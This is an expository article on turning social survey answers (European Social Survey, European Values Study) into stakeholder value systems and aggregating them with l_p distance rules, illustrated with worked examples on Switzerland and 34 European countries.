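# Using survey data to represent stakeholders' values in machine-assisted collective decisions

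## From survey answers to a group decision

Value-based decision support is a way of making collective decisions in which a computer program scores the options against a numerical model of what the stakeholders consider important. The stakeholders are everyone the decision affects, whether or not they take part in making it. Researchers use survey answers to build a separate model for each person or group, then combine these into one model that a city council or a piece of software can use to choose between options. Most of these researchers are computer scientists who want AI systems to act in line with human values, and many of them take their data from large social surveys that other people designed for different purposes.

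One reason not to rely on a vote for each decision is that most people don't take part. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, discuss participatory budgeting, in which residents propose ways to spend part of a public budget and then vote on the proposals. Paris runs one of the most successful of these schemes, yet in 2023 it drew only 137,622 participants, about 6.5% of the city's population. Some studies suggest that participants are wealthier than average, although Abia and colleagues concede that the evidence on this is limited. Residents who don't participate still pay taxes and live with the outcome. A representative survey includes such people, so a model built on it can reflect their concerns as well. Earlier work by Serramia and other co-authors showed that an allocation based on both the votes and a model of the whole society's values could largely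 satisfy participants and non-participants.

The other reason is that a model of how much residents care about safety or tradition can be reused for decisions that nobody had thought of when the survey took place, whereas a vote on a bicycle lane only shows what residents think of that lane. Abia and colleagues imagine a small government using one such model for policy-making, communicating policy and participatory budgets. However, somebody has to work out how each new option affects each value, and the respondents may never see the option. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, would prefer to infer values from people's choices and the reasons they give for them, because people who are asked directly about their values often give incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match their behaviour.

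### Values, value systems and aggregation principles

A value is something a person considers important in general, such as tradition or security. It differs from a preference for a particular option. For example, two residents may both want a new tram line, one because trams are safer than cars and the other because the line would stop outside their door.

A value system is a model of one person's or one group's values. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) lists four things it needs: the values relevant to the context, the options under consideration, a judgement of how far each option promotes or harms each value, and the person's preferences among the values. The judgements are called value interpretations, and researchers often score them from -1 (the option harms the value as much as possible) to 1 (it promotes the value as much as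 possible). The preferences can be value weights, which are numbers for how much each value counts relative to the others. Some researchers use a ranking instead, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) notes. A ranking can show that safety comes before tradition, but not by how much.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between weights and interpretations with four friends who must choose between a private car and car sharing. The relevant values are power, tradition and safety. One friend gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other two values 0.2 each. He then scores each option from 1 to 7 under each value. The private car gets 6 for power, because with a shared car he cannot leave whenever he likes, but only 3 for safety, because he thinks he drives badly. It also gets 3 for tradition,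 because he is used to carpooling. Car sharing gets 2 for power and 5 for both tradition and safety. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 3.6 for the private car and 4.4 for car sharing. A friend with the same weights but more faith in his own driving could easily prefer the private car.

Interpretations can differ much more sharply than this. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of funerals, where they say Western mourners show respect by wearing black and mourners in Asian cultures do so by wearing white. Abia and colleagues consider two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A program that averages their interpretations would describe the group as putting security first and being roughly neutral about guns, which neither person is.

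An aggregation principle is the ethical rule for combining people's value systems. A utilitarian principle selects the result with the smallest total disagreement across the group, which tends to be near the majority's position. An egalitarian principle minimizes the disagreement of the person furthest from the result. Researchers express both as settings of a single distance formula. These principles are easy to confuse with values, and Trevorrow and Ajmeri illustrate the difference in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems* with an invented citizen called Charlie. Charlie's values are hedonistic, and he wants the new metro station near his house, but he thinks the city should decide on utilitarian grounds. If the city builds stations only in the most populous districts and Charlie lives elsewhere, the decision follows his principle without serving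 his values.

The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. A person can value equal treatment for everyone and still think that a group should go with its majority. Calling that person "egalitarian" leaves it unclear whether the word refers to their values or to their view of how a group should decide.

### Identification, estimation, aggregation

Liscio and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The first, identification, determines which values bear on the decision. General lists of human values exist, but Liscio and colleagues consider them too generic for most practical purposes and point out that priorities shift with context. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. The second step, estimation, produces a value system for each stakeholder, traditionally from a survey with a fixed list of values. In the third step, aggregation,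 a program combines the individual value systems into one for the group. The result is called the consensus value system, which is slightly misleading because the program computes it without anyone having to agree to it.

The steps depend on one another. Liscio and colleagues imagine a stakeholder, Amber, whose estimated value system looks very different from society's. She may be unusual, but the list of values may also lack what she cares about, or the researchers may have misread her behaviour. Careful aggregation would not fix either mistake. Researchers who reuse an existing survey are especially at risk of missing values that matter to people, because the questionnaire's designers decided years earlier which values anyone could express.

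Research in this area still usually starts from the scheme. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues both do, but their last step produces several value systems for different groups instead of one for everybody.

### Where the answers come from

The European Social Survey is a cross-national survey that has run in rounds since 2002. Its questions cover social and political attitudes, including attitudes to welfare. According to the survey's booklet *The Human Values Scale* (2023), respondents also give their age, gender and economic circumstances so that researchers can compare groups. Trevorrow and Ajmeri give the minimum sample as 1,500 people per country, or fewer where the population is below two million.

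Every round includes a set of questions by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory of basic values holds that people across cultures distinguish ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. It arranges them in a circle according to whether their underlying goals are compatible or conflict. (A 2012 revision divides them into 19.) To measure the ten, Schwartz wrote 21 short portraits of imaginary people, which respondents rate on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". *Bringing values back in* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) describes the first round, in which representative samples in 20 countries answered these questions.

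The survey used the 21 portraits until Round 11, then replaced them in Round 12 (2025-26) with a shorter scale of 20 single-sentence items. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers cannot compare scores from the two versions directly. Researchers therefore cannot update a value system built on the old questions simply by adding the new answers.

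Lera-Leri and colleagues use the European Values Study, a separate and extensive survey of European citizens, to characterise entire countries. Each country takes the place of a person in the model.

Participatory Value Evaluation starts from a concrete policy problem instead of general questions about life. In 2020, residents of a Dutch municipality each distributed 100 points among six energy policy options that policymakers had developed with a panel of 45 citizens. Researchers then estimated the residents' values from their points and the reasons they gave.

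### A worked example: Switzerland

Trevorrow and Ajmeri use answers from the 2016 round of the European Social Survey to build a small value system for each country. It contains two values, tradition and hedonism, and one option, a social benefit scheme covering the whole European Union. For Switzerland the value weights are 0.54 for tradition and 0.46 for hedonism. The judgements of the scheme are 0.15 under tradition and 0.26 under hedonism, on the scale from -1 to 1. The score for the scheme is the weighted sum:

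$$0.54 \times 0.15 + 0.46 \times 0.26 = 0.081 + 0.120 \approx 0.20$$

A score of 0 would mean indifference and 1 the strongest possible support, so Switzerland comes out mildly in favour. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on choices that several people made beforehand.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri measure tradition and hedonism with one portrait each, taken from the survey's *ESS8 source questionnaires* (2023). The tradition portrait describes someone who finds tradition important and tries to follow the customs of their religion or family. The hedonism portrait describes someone who finds it important to have a good time and likes to "spoil" themselves. The usual scoring, which the German social science institute GESIS documents, averages two portraits for each of these values. The second tradition portrait is about being humble and modest, so a devout person who isn't modest would get a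 higher tradition score from Trevorrow and Ajmeri's method than from the usual one. Either version may fail to capture tradition as Schwartz meant it.

Interviewers described the scheme as one that would ensure a basic standard of living for poor people anywhere in the European Union, with richer member countries paying more. Respondents chose among four answers, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", with no neutral option. The question was mandatory only in EU countries, and the Swiss score concerns a scheme for a union that Switzerland does not belong to.

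The next step is to code the answers as numbers. On the portraits, 1 means the respondent is very much like the person described and 6 means not like them at all, so a low number means that the value matters a great deal to the respondent. GESIS recommends reversing the answers before computing scores. Trevorrow and Ajmeri then express each country's priorities as a comparison between the two values, where 0.5 means indifference. Switzerland is close to indifferent, at 0.54.

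The judgements require a bolder step. Interviewers asked only one question about the scheme, whether the respondent was for or against it, and the coding has to derive two numbers from the answer. They did not ask whether the scheme promotes tradition or hedonism, so the figures 0.15 and 0.26 stand in for value interpretations that no respondent gave.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri also average the answers by country. An average of 0.20 could come from a country of lukewarm supporters or from one where enthusiasts somewhat outnumber determined opponents. This averaging already combines people's views before any aggregation principle is applied. To check that the grouping was not driving their results, Trevorrow and Ajmeri repeated their analysis with individual respondents in place of countries.

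Finally, the weighted sum is itself a rule, and it lets a gain on one value make up for a loss on another. Someone who regards a tradition as non-negotiable would reject that. The rule causes little trouble in the Swiss case because both judgements are positive, so the score falls between 0.15 and 0.26 whatever the weights. Weights matter much more when the judgements pull in opposite directions. Another of Trevorrow and Ajmeri's invented citizens, Alice, has weights of 0.8 for tradition and 0.2 for hedonism, and thinks a policy harms tradition (-0.9) and promotes hedonism (1). Her score is -0.52. With the two weights swapped, it would be 0.62, and she would support the policy. Combining Switzerland with the other countries still requires a second rule, the aggregation principle.

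### Three kinds of weight

The word "weight" has three meanings in this field, and all of them can apply to the same dataset.

The 0.54 for tradition is a value weight. It belongs inside one value system and compares one value with another.

An influence weight sets how much one person or group counts in the aggregation. Lera-Leri and colleagues call it "social influence". Trevorrow and Ajmeri treat all preferences equally, so in their country-level analysis Switzerland counts for as much as Germany, which has roughly ten times as many people. Each person in Switzerland therefore has roughly ten times the influence of a person in Germany, and survey answers cannot settle whether countries or individuals should have equal influence.

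A survey weight corrects for a sample that does not match its population. Suppose people over 60 make up 30% of a country's adults but 40% of those who answered. Each of their answers then gets a weight of 0.75 (30 divided by 40), and each answer from a younger person gets about 1.17 (70 divided by 60). Survey weights are very common, and one dataset may contain several, according to guidance from CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives. In the Swiss example, a correction of this kind could change the 0.54, 0.15 and 0.26, because all three are averages over respondents. It would not change Switzerland's influence on the joint result.

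## The mathematics of combining many value systems into one

To combine Switzerland's value system with those of other countries, a program must measure how far a proposed consensus is from each of them. It can then search for the consensus with the least disagreement. González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, showed that three well-known ethical principles are special cases of minimising one family of distances. Research on aggregating value systems has built on that family.

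### The distance formula

For a list of numbers, such as value weights, the distance is

$$U_p = \left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_i\,\lvert R_i[j]-R_S[j]\rvert^{p}\right]^{1/p}$$

Each of $n$ people or countries supplies $m$ numbers. $R_i[j]$ is the number that person $i$ gives for item $j$, such as the weight they put on tradition, and $R_S[j]$ is the consensus number for that item, which the program has to find. The vertical bars give the size of the gap between the two numbers, ignoring its direction, and $w_i$ is person $i$'s influence weight. The exponent $p$, which is at least 1, determines how much one large gap counts relative to several small ones. A gap of 0.4 counts as much as four gaps of 0.1 at $p = 1$, but as much as sixteen at $p = 2$. The outer power $1/p$ returns the total to the original units without changing which consensus is best. A person's residual is their remaining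 distance from the consensus.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, recast this as $\ell_p$-regression, a standard optimisation problem. The task is to find the $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert Ax-b\rVert_p$$

where $b$ is one long column holding everybody's numbers, $x$ is the consensus, and the matrix $A$ repeats $x$ once per person so that the subtraction lines up. The program multiplies each person's block of $A$ and $b$ by $w_i^{1/p}$, which turns back into $w_i$ when the formula raises it to the power $p$. Despite its name, this regression doesn't predict anything. Its advantage is that programmers can use algorithms that already exist.

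Lera-Leri and colleagues run the minimisation twice, once for the value interpretations and once for the preferences among values. They assume that everybody shares the same list of values and options, so those need no combining. The interpretations and preferences are usually on different scales. Running the minimisations separately changes the result only at $p = \infty$, because for any finite $p$ the total is a sum and each item's share can be minimised independently.

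### Five countries, three consensuses

The effect of $p$ is easiest to see with a single number. Lera-Leri and colleagues measure each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its respondents who say religion is important in their lives, and treat 0.5 as indifference. Five of their countries are the Czech Republic (0.22), Denmark (0.24), Germany (0.36), Croatia (0.61) and Georgia (0.94). Suppose all five have equal influence.

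At $p = 1$ the program minimises the sum of the distances. If the consensus starts at 0.30 and moves up by 0.01, it gets closer to three countries and further from two, so the sum falls by 0.01. Moving up keeps reducing the sum until there is as much influence below the consensus as above it. That point is the weighted median, which here is Germany's value of 0.36.

At $p = 2$ the program minimises the sum of the squared distances. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

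$$\sum_i w_i\,(x-R_i)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is the weighted mean. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that the result also holds for entire tables of numbers. For the five countries, the weighted mean is 2.37 divided by 5, or 0.474.

As $p$ grows, the largest gap increasingly dominates the total, and in the limit it is all that counts. The furthest country from any consensus is always either the lowest or the highest, so the best the program can do is to place the consensus halfway between them: (0.22 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.58. Each solution is the best by its own standard and worse by the other two:

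| Exponent | Consensus | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ (median) | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.433 | 0.58 |
| $p = 2$ (mean) | 0.474 | 1.204 | 0.368 | 0.466 |
| $p = \infty$ (midpoint) | 0.58 | 1.31 | 0.424 | 0.36 |

Permissiveness ranks first under the median and the mean, but religiosity ranks first under the midpoint, even though the survey answers are the same. Denmark, Germany and Croatia have no effect on the midpoint. Lera-Leri and colleagues get the same midpoint, 0.58, when they combine all 34 countries in their data.

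Influence weights work as expected at $p = 1$ and $p = 2$. If Georgia has five times the influence of each other country, the mean ($p = 2$) rises to 0.68 and the median ($p = 1$) to 0.94. Georgia now holds more than half of the total influence, so it decides the median alone. The midpoint stays at 0.58 because the outer power weakens the weights as $p$ increases. A gap of size $d$ with weight $w$ contributes $(w\,d^p)^{1/p} = w^{1/p}d$, and $w^{1/p}$ approaches 1. A weight of 5 multiplies the gap by 2.24 at $p = 2$, by 1.17 at $p = 10$ and by 1.02 at $p = 100$.

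At $p = \infty$, a member with a tiny positive weight counts as much as any other, while a member with a weight of exactly zero doesn't count at all. If a researcher entered survey weights as $w_i$ for individual respondents, differences between positive weights would therefore have no effect. A designer who wants to preserve those differences at $p = \infty$ has to multiply each gap by its weight before raising the result to the power $p$.

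### Several values at once

At $p = \infty$, the program minimises the largest gap anywhere in the table. When the consensus has more than one number, the solution is often not unique, because items with smaller gaps can move without affecting the largest one. In the five-country data, the widest split is over how non-religious respondents judge divorce, with Denmark at 0.75 and Georgia at -0.32, so any consensus is at least 0.535 away from one of them. If a program handled preferences and judgements together, the preference for religiosity could be anywhere between 0.405 and 0.755 without creating a larger gap, which means it could fall on either side of indifference.

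Running the two minimisations separately removes that freedom but leaves some in the judgements. For example, the consensus on how religious respondents judge parenthood by same-sex couples could be anywhere from -0.285 to -0.175. Taking the midpoint of every item gives a single answer, but that rule is not part of the formula. In a master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) argues that the solution is unique for every $p$ above 1. The argument relies on strict convexity, which means roughly that a mixture of two equally good solutions would always be better than either. Strict convexity fails at $p = \infty$. It also fails at $p = 1$, as Abia Alonso recognises. Without Georgia, for example, any number from 0.24 to 0.36 would be a median of the other four countries.

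A second complication is that the combined value weights have to add up to 1. They always do with two values, but may not with three. Abia Alonso shows this with three people who each give their entire weight to a different value. Each value then has a median weight of 0, a midpoint of 0.5 and a mean of one third, so the medians add up to 0, the midpoints to 1.5, and only the means to 1.

The program therefore has to search only among valid weights. In this example, that restores the answer of one third each at $p = \infty$. But at $p = 1$ the formula is majoritarian, and because no value has majority support, it does not favour any valid set of weights over another. Each value has one supporter at 1 and two people at 0, so a consensus weight of $x$ produces a total distance of $(1-x)+2x = 1+x$. Valid weights sum to 1, so the total across the three values is always 4, even when one person's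 favourite value gets all the weight.

### Other exponents

Linear programming solves the cases $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, and $p = 2$ needs only a weighted mean. For other exponents, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares. The basic idea is to solve a harder problem by taking weighted means repeatedly:

1. Start with the ordinary mean and calculate everybody's residual.
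2. Multiply each person's influence by the size of their residual raised to the power $p-2$, so that for $p$ above 2 people far from the consensus count for more.
3. Calculate a new weighted mean and repeat.

If this process converges, it converges to the correct answer, but it may not converge. For the five countries at $p = 3$, the first mean is 0.474, reweighting moves it to 0.560, and reweighting again moves it back to 0.474, so it alternates between these two values forever. The correct answer, 0.516, lies between them. Near the solution, each step multiplies the remaining error by about $2-p$. At $p = 2.5$ the error changes sign and halves with each step, at $p = 3$ it changes sign without shrinking, and at $p = 3.5$ it changes sign and grows by half. This fits the behaviour described in *Fast Algorithms for $\ell_p$-Regression* (2022), where the basic method converges for $p$ between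 1.5 and 3 and diverges at about 3.5.

Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019), in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression*, avoid this problem with a modified algorithm. It adds a constant to all the weights so that people with residuals near zero don't drop out of the calculation. It also checks how far to move in the proposed direction, so a step never increases the total distance. In their experiments, it solved problems with a 1,000-by-850 table of numbers in at most about 2.5 seconds, even at $p = 50$.

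Lera-Leri and colleagues write that the algorithm converges for any $p$, but the proof by Adil and colleagues covers only $p \geq 2$. This does not affect Lera-Leri and colleagues' results, since they use whole-number exponents and treat $p = 1$ separately. It would matter to someone who wanted $p = 1.4$, perhaps because respondents' answers about fairness led to that value. Even then, if the numbers don't have to add up to 1, there is a simpler method: the problem splits into one small problem per item, and a program can solve each by trying values and narrowing the range.

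### What "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" assume

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the solution at $p = 1$ utilitarian and say it maximises total welfare. The formula contains distances rather than welfare, so their claim assumes that each person's welfare equals minus their distance from the consensus. On that assumption, moving the consensus from 0.1 to 0.2 away from somebody hurts them as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 away. If people barely notice small gaps but mind large ones, a different consensus maximises total welfare.

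Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues make precisely this kind of alternative assumption. In their model, a person whose own judgement is $x_i$ and whose weight for the value in question is $\omega_i$ gets the following utility from a consensus judgement $x$:

$$u_i(x)=-\left(\frac{x-x_i}{1-\omega_i}\right)^2$$

Maximising the sum of these utilities gives a weighted mean, not a median. In the comparison of methods on the Dutch energy data, the "utilitarian" solution at $p = 1$ gives some participants very low utilities. This is not surprising, because that solution does not maximise the measure of utility used in the comparison.

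Their formula also gives people who put more weight on a value more influence over the consensus about it. The four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing rate the safety of the private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and their weights for safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing by $1-\omega_i$ before squaring gives the second friend four times as much influence on the consensus as the first. Total utility therefore peaks at a rating of about 3.06, compared with an ordinary mean of 3.5. One can argue that people who care more about safety should have more say on it, but this is a substantive ethical choice.

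The "egalitarian" rule requires a different assumption, that distances are comparable between people. At 0.58, the Czech Republic and Georgia are both 0.36 from the consensus, and the rule treats them as equally badly off. If each unit of distance were twice as bad for the Czechs, equal losses would require a consensus of 0.46, where the Czech gap is 0.24 and the Georgian gap is 0.48. The group would then switch from religiosity to permissiveness. The program cannot determine from the answers which comparison is right.

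Even if distances are comparable, the person furthest from the consensus need not be badly off in any other respect. Abia and colleagues link $p = \infty$ to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for disadvantaged members of society, and suggest using it to help minorities, such as residents who need ramps instead of stairs. But the rule favours whoever has the most unusual numbers, who could equally be a wealthy resident with eccentric opinions. Their suggestion that an intermediate $p$ could compensate for low turnout among poorer residents also seems mistaken, because raising $p$ gives more weight to unusual views, whoever holds them. If poorer residents are missing from the data, survey weights address the problem directly.

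Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. Abia Alonso calls the mean "egalitarian" and the midpoint "fairness", while Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that maximising a sum of utilities could count as egalitarian, although utilitarians usually recommend this. A decision-maker would therefore do better to ask for the median, the mean or the midpoint by name. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out González-Pachón and Romero's third principle, named after Marx, because it often yields a problem with no solution, so it hardly appears in this field.

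### Exaggerated answers

Suppose the five numbers came from five people instead of countries, and each person wants the consensus to be as close as possible to their own position. The fourth person's true position is 0.61. What happens if they answer 1 instead?

Under the mean, the consensus rises from 0.474 to 0.552, so exaggerating more than halves their distance from it. Under the midpoint, it rises from 0.58 to 0.61, the value they wanted. Under the median, it stays at 0.36. Anyone above the median can raise their answer as far as they like without moving the consensus, and if they lower their answer below the median, the consensus can only move away from them. The same holds in reverse for people below the median. Answering honestly is therefore a best choice under the median, whatever the others do.

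*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends median-based procedures for this reason when stakeholders must agree on a numerical threshold, such as the maximum bias that a system for filtering job applications may show. The protection applies to one number at a time and does not automatically extend to value weights that must add up to 1, because changing the answer for one value can then affect the consensus on another.

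Exaggeration affects the mean less in larger groups. In a survey of 1,500 people with equal influence, one exaggerated answer can move the mean by at most 1/1,500 of the scale, so few people would bother. The midpoint is vulnerable at any size, since a single respondent can move it by up to half the scale. It may hardly move in a large survey, but only because somebody has already chosen each extreme, which makes the consensus the middle of the scale. Respondents to a general social survey also have little reason to exaggerate, because they don't know that their answers may later guide a decision. That would change if a city announced that it was using the survey to allocate its budget.

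### Rules for rankings

When people supply rankings, several much older methods are available. Suppose five people rank three values. Three people put safety first, tradition second and nature third. The other two put tradition first, nature second and safety third.

Suppose three people rank safety first, tradition second and nature third, while two people rank tradition first, nature second and safety third. The Borda rule gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. Tradition gets 7 points, safety 6 and nature 2, so tradition comes first. The Kemeny rule chooses the order with the fewest contradictions, counting one each time the order reverses a pair of values in someone's ranking. The majority's order reverses two pairs for each of the two people in the minority, which makes 4 contradictions. Every other order makes at least 5, so safety comes first.

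The Nash product multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, so it needs numerical utilities as well as rankings. Suppose each person's utility from giving priority to a value equals their weight for that value, and everybody gives 0.6 to their first value, 0.3 to their second and 0.1 to their third. Safety gets $0.6^3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0022$ and tradition gets $0.3^3 \times 0.6^2 = 0.0097$. Tradition wins because nobody ranks it last. If the three supporters of safety felt more strongly, with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, safety would win instead, even though all five rankings would be unchanged. A single weight of zero makes a value's product zero, so the rule gives everybody something close to a veto.

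Two of these rules, Borda and Kemeny, are closely related to the distance formula. When applied to the positions 1, 2 and 3, the formula at $p = 2$ gives average positions of 1.6 for tradition, 1.8 for safety and 2.6 for nature. Average positions always produce the same order as Borda points. The Kemeny rule also minimises a total distance, as Abia and colleagues point out, but its distance is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. In this example, it produces the same order as the formula at $p = 1$, which gives median positions of 1 for safety, 2 for tradition and 3 for nature.

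Readers who know social choice theory may wonder whether Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out this project. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions: if everybody ranks one option above another, the group does too; the group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two; and no single person dictates the result.

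The Borda rule breaks the second condition. If the two people in the minority swap nature and safety in their rankings, safety rises to 8 points and overtakes tradition, although nobody has changed how they rank safety against tradition. The Kemeny rule meets the first and third conditions, so by the theorem it must break the second as well. When value systems are rankings, the group's order of two values can therefore depend on which other values the researchers included in the list.

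The theorem does not show that every rule is equally bad or that aggregation is impossible. It does not apply to two values, as in the five-country example. Nor does it apply to averages of value weights, provided that the weights are not just numerical but comparable between people. The average weights of safety and tradition depend only on the weights that people give to those two values. Abia and colleagues mention that Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow comparisons between people. Averaging therefore avoids the theorem by relying on the same assumption of comparability as the word "egalitarian".

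Social choice theory offers other tests. Bachmann and colleagues discuss anonymity, which requires a rule to ignore who holds which preferences, and participation, which requires that taking part never gives a person a worse result than staying away. Weighting influence by population violates anonymity, but Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always desirable, since a decision may affect some stakeholders much more than others. The median, the mean and the midpoint all satisfy participation when the result is a single number, but much less is known about complete value systems. Abia and colleagues criticise Lera-Leri and colleagues for not studying such properties, and argue that researchers will have to generalise the classic properties or invent new ones.

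### Opposed meanings of one value

Abia and colleagues' more serious objection concerns the interpretations. In their example, two people both put security first but disagree about guns. Suppose both give security a weight of 0.8 and freedom 0.2. The supporter of gun ownership rates it 1 under security, the opponent rates it -1, and both rate it 0.5 under freedom, so their scores for gun ownership are 0.9 and -0.7. The averaged value system keeps the weight of 0.8 for security but has an interpretation of 0, so security has no effect on the decision. The consensus score of 0.1 comes entirely from freedom, which both people considered minor.

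Separate aggregation can also lose information about how strongly people with each interpretation care about the value. Suppose instead that the supporter of gun ownership gives security a weight of 0.9, the opponent gives it 0.1, and their other value has no bearing on guns. Their scores are 0.9 and -0.1, which average 0.4. But the averaged weight is 0.5 and the averaged interpretation is 0, so the consensus score is 0. The average of a product is not the product of the averages when the two quantities are correlated. People who feel strongly about a value may well interpret it differently from those who don't, and averaging weights and interpretations separately discards that connection. Abia Alonso likewise criticizes Lera-Leri and colleagues for aggregating interpretations and preferences independently, although the two are closely related.

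Abia and colleagues propose several remedies. A program could leave out a value if people interpret it too differently, which makes the consensus value system incomplete but not misleading. It could also produce separate consensuses for different groups. Or researchers could split a value such as security into "public security" and "private security", each with a fixed meaning, so that people differ only in how much weight they give to each. Abia Alonso prefers this last approach. It makes weights comparable, but somebody has to decide what each value implies for each option, and people who disagree with that decision have no way to say so. It is also difficult to apply to an existing survey, because if the questionnaire asked about security in general, nobody can tell afterwards which kind a respondent had in mind.

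Their most original proposal is minimal decision divergence. Instead of looking for weights close to people's weights, a program would look for a value system whose judgements of the options are close to people's own judgements. Abia Alonso works this out for values with shared interpretations. Person $k$'s score for option $a$ is the familiar weighted sum, $J_k(a)=\sum_i w_i^k v_i(a)$, where $w_i^k$ is the weight that the person gives to value $i$ and $v_i(a)$ is the shared interpretation. In simplified form, the program then chooses the consensus weights that minimise

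$$\left[\sum_k\sum_a \lvert J_k(a)-J_S(a)\rvert^p\right]^{1/p}$$

where $J_S(a)$ is the score that the consensus weights give to the option.

The two methods give the same result at $p = 2$, where Abia Alonso proves that averaging people's weights also minimises the divergence in decisions. They also agree when there are only two people or two values. With more of both, the results differ at other exponents. In one random example with four people, five values and five options, the second value's consensus weight at $p = 1$ fell from 0.20 to 0.06 and the third value's rose from 0.15 to 0.26. In simulations with ten people and ten values, the two methods never ranked the values in the same order at $p = 1$, and did so in only three of ten cases at $p = \infty$.

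Some of that difference may be arbitrary. If there are fewer options than values, many sets of weights can give every option the same score, and the program has no basis for choosing among them. Abia Alonso overlooks this in claiming that the solution is unique, and the simulations include cases with a single option.

The proposal could do more when interpretations are personal. In the second gun example, a program that compares decisions would have a target score of 0.4 at $p = 2$, which preserves the link between weights and meanings. But a weight of 0.5 with an interpretation of 0.8 gives the same score as a weight of 0.8 with an interpretation of 0.5, so the consensus would no longer show clearly what the group means by security. In the first example, the score would still be 0.1, which is far from what either person wants.

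Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues apply the principle less directly, by limiting how far a group's weights and interpretations may move from each member's own. Their method avoids the comparison of every decision that Abia and colleagues' direct version requires. Abia and colleagues recommend the direct version mainly where there are few options or a representative sample of them. A city that uses it must know roughly what it will have to decide before it builds the model, and so loses part of the advantage of a reusable value system.

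## National surveys converted into country value systems

The five countries in the worked example come from a larger exercise. Lera-Leri and colleagues built value systems for 34 countries from the 2017 round of the European Values Study and combined them, first in 2022 and again in 2024 with more values of $p$. According to the European Values Study's *full release of the evs2017 integrated datasets*, the main dataset covers 34 countries and 56,491 respondents. This is secondary analysis, since the researchers reused answers that others had collected for another purpose. Lera-Leri and colleagues say that their simplified example is meant only to illustrate their method, not to describe European values realistically. But because they published the figures for every country, anyone can change their choices one at a time and see how much the result depends on each.

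### Turning three questions into six numbers

Each country's value system covers two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples. It therefore needs two value weights and four interpretations.

The weights come from one question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. Lera-Leri and colleagues count people who chose either of the top two of four answers as religious and the others as non-religious. The religious share becomes the country's weight for religiosity, and the rest becomes its weight for permissiveness. A respondent who finds religion unimportant therefore counts as permissive, whatever they think about sex or marriage. Lera-Leri and colleagues acknowledge that secularism may seem a better opposite to religiosity. They chose permissiveness because it relates specifically to sexual freedom, which fits their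 other available questions, on divorce and homosexual couples.

The interpretations come from the other two questions. One asks whether divorce can be justified, from 1 for never to 10 for always. The other asks whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement. In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) convert each answer $x$ to a scale from -1 to 1, using $(x-5.5)/4.5$ for divorce and $-(x-3)/2$ for parenthood. The average among religious respondents is the interpretation under religiosity, and the average among non-religious respondents is the interpretation under permissiveness.

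| Country | Weight for religiosity | Weight for permissiveness | Parenthood, religious | Parenthood, non-religious | Divorce, religious | Divorce, non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 0.94 | 0.06 | -0.71 | -0.60 | -0.50 | -0.32 |
| Germany | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Czechia | 0.22 | 0.78 | -0.09 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Each weight is the share of respondents assigned to a value. Germany's 0.36 for religiosity means that 36% of respondents called religion important, not that the typical German gives religiosity 36% of the total weight. The coding assigns each person entirely to one value, so a country where everybody found religion fairly important would get a weight of 1 for religiosity.

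Despite their name, the interpretations measure whether a group of people approves of an action rather than how far the action promotes a value. Non-religious Georgians somewhat disapprove of divorce, so in Georgia's value system divorce harms permissiveness (-0.32), which is nearly a contradiction. Religious Germans also rate homosexual parenthood higher (0.20) than non-religious Georgians do (-0.60), so nationality matters more than religiosity here.

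### The consensus for 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues compute each consensus twice, once with equal influence for all countries and once with influence proportional to population. The table gives the consensus weight for religiosity. The weight for permissiveness is 1 minus that number, so religiosity has the larger weight wherever the number is above 0.5.

| Exponent | Equal influence | Influence by population |
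|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| $p = 2$ | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| $p = 3$ | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| $p = \infty$ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

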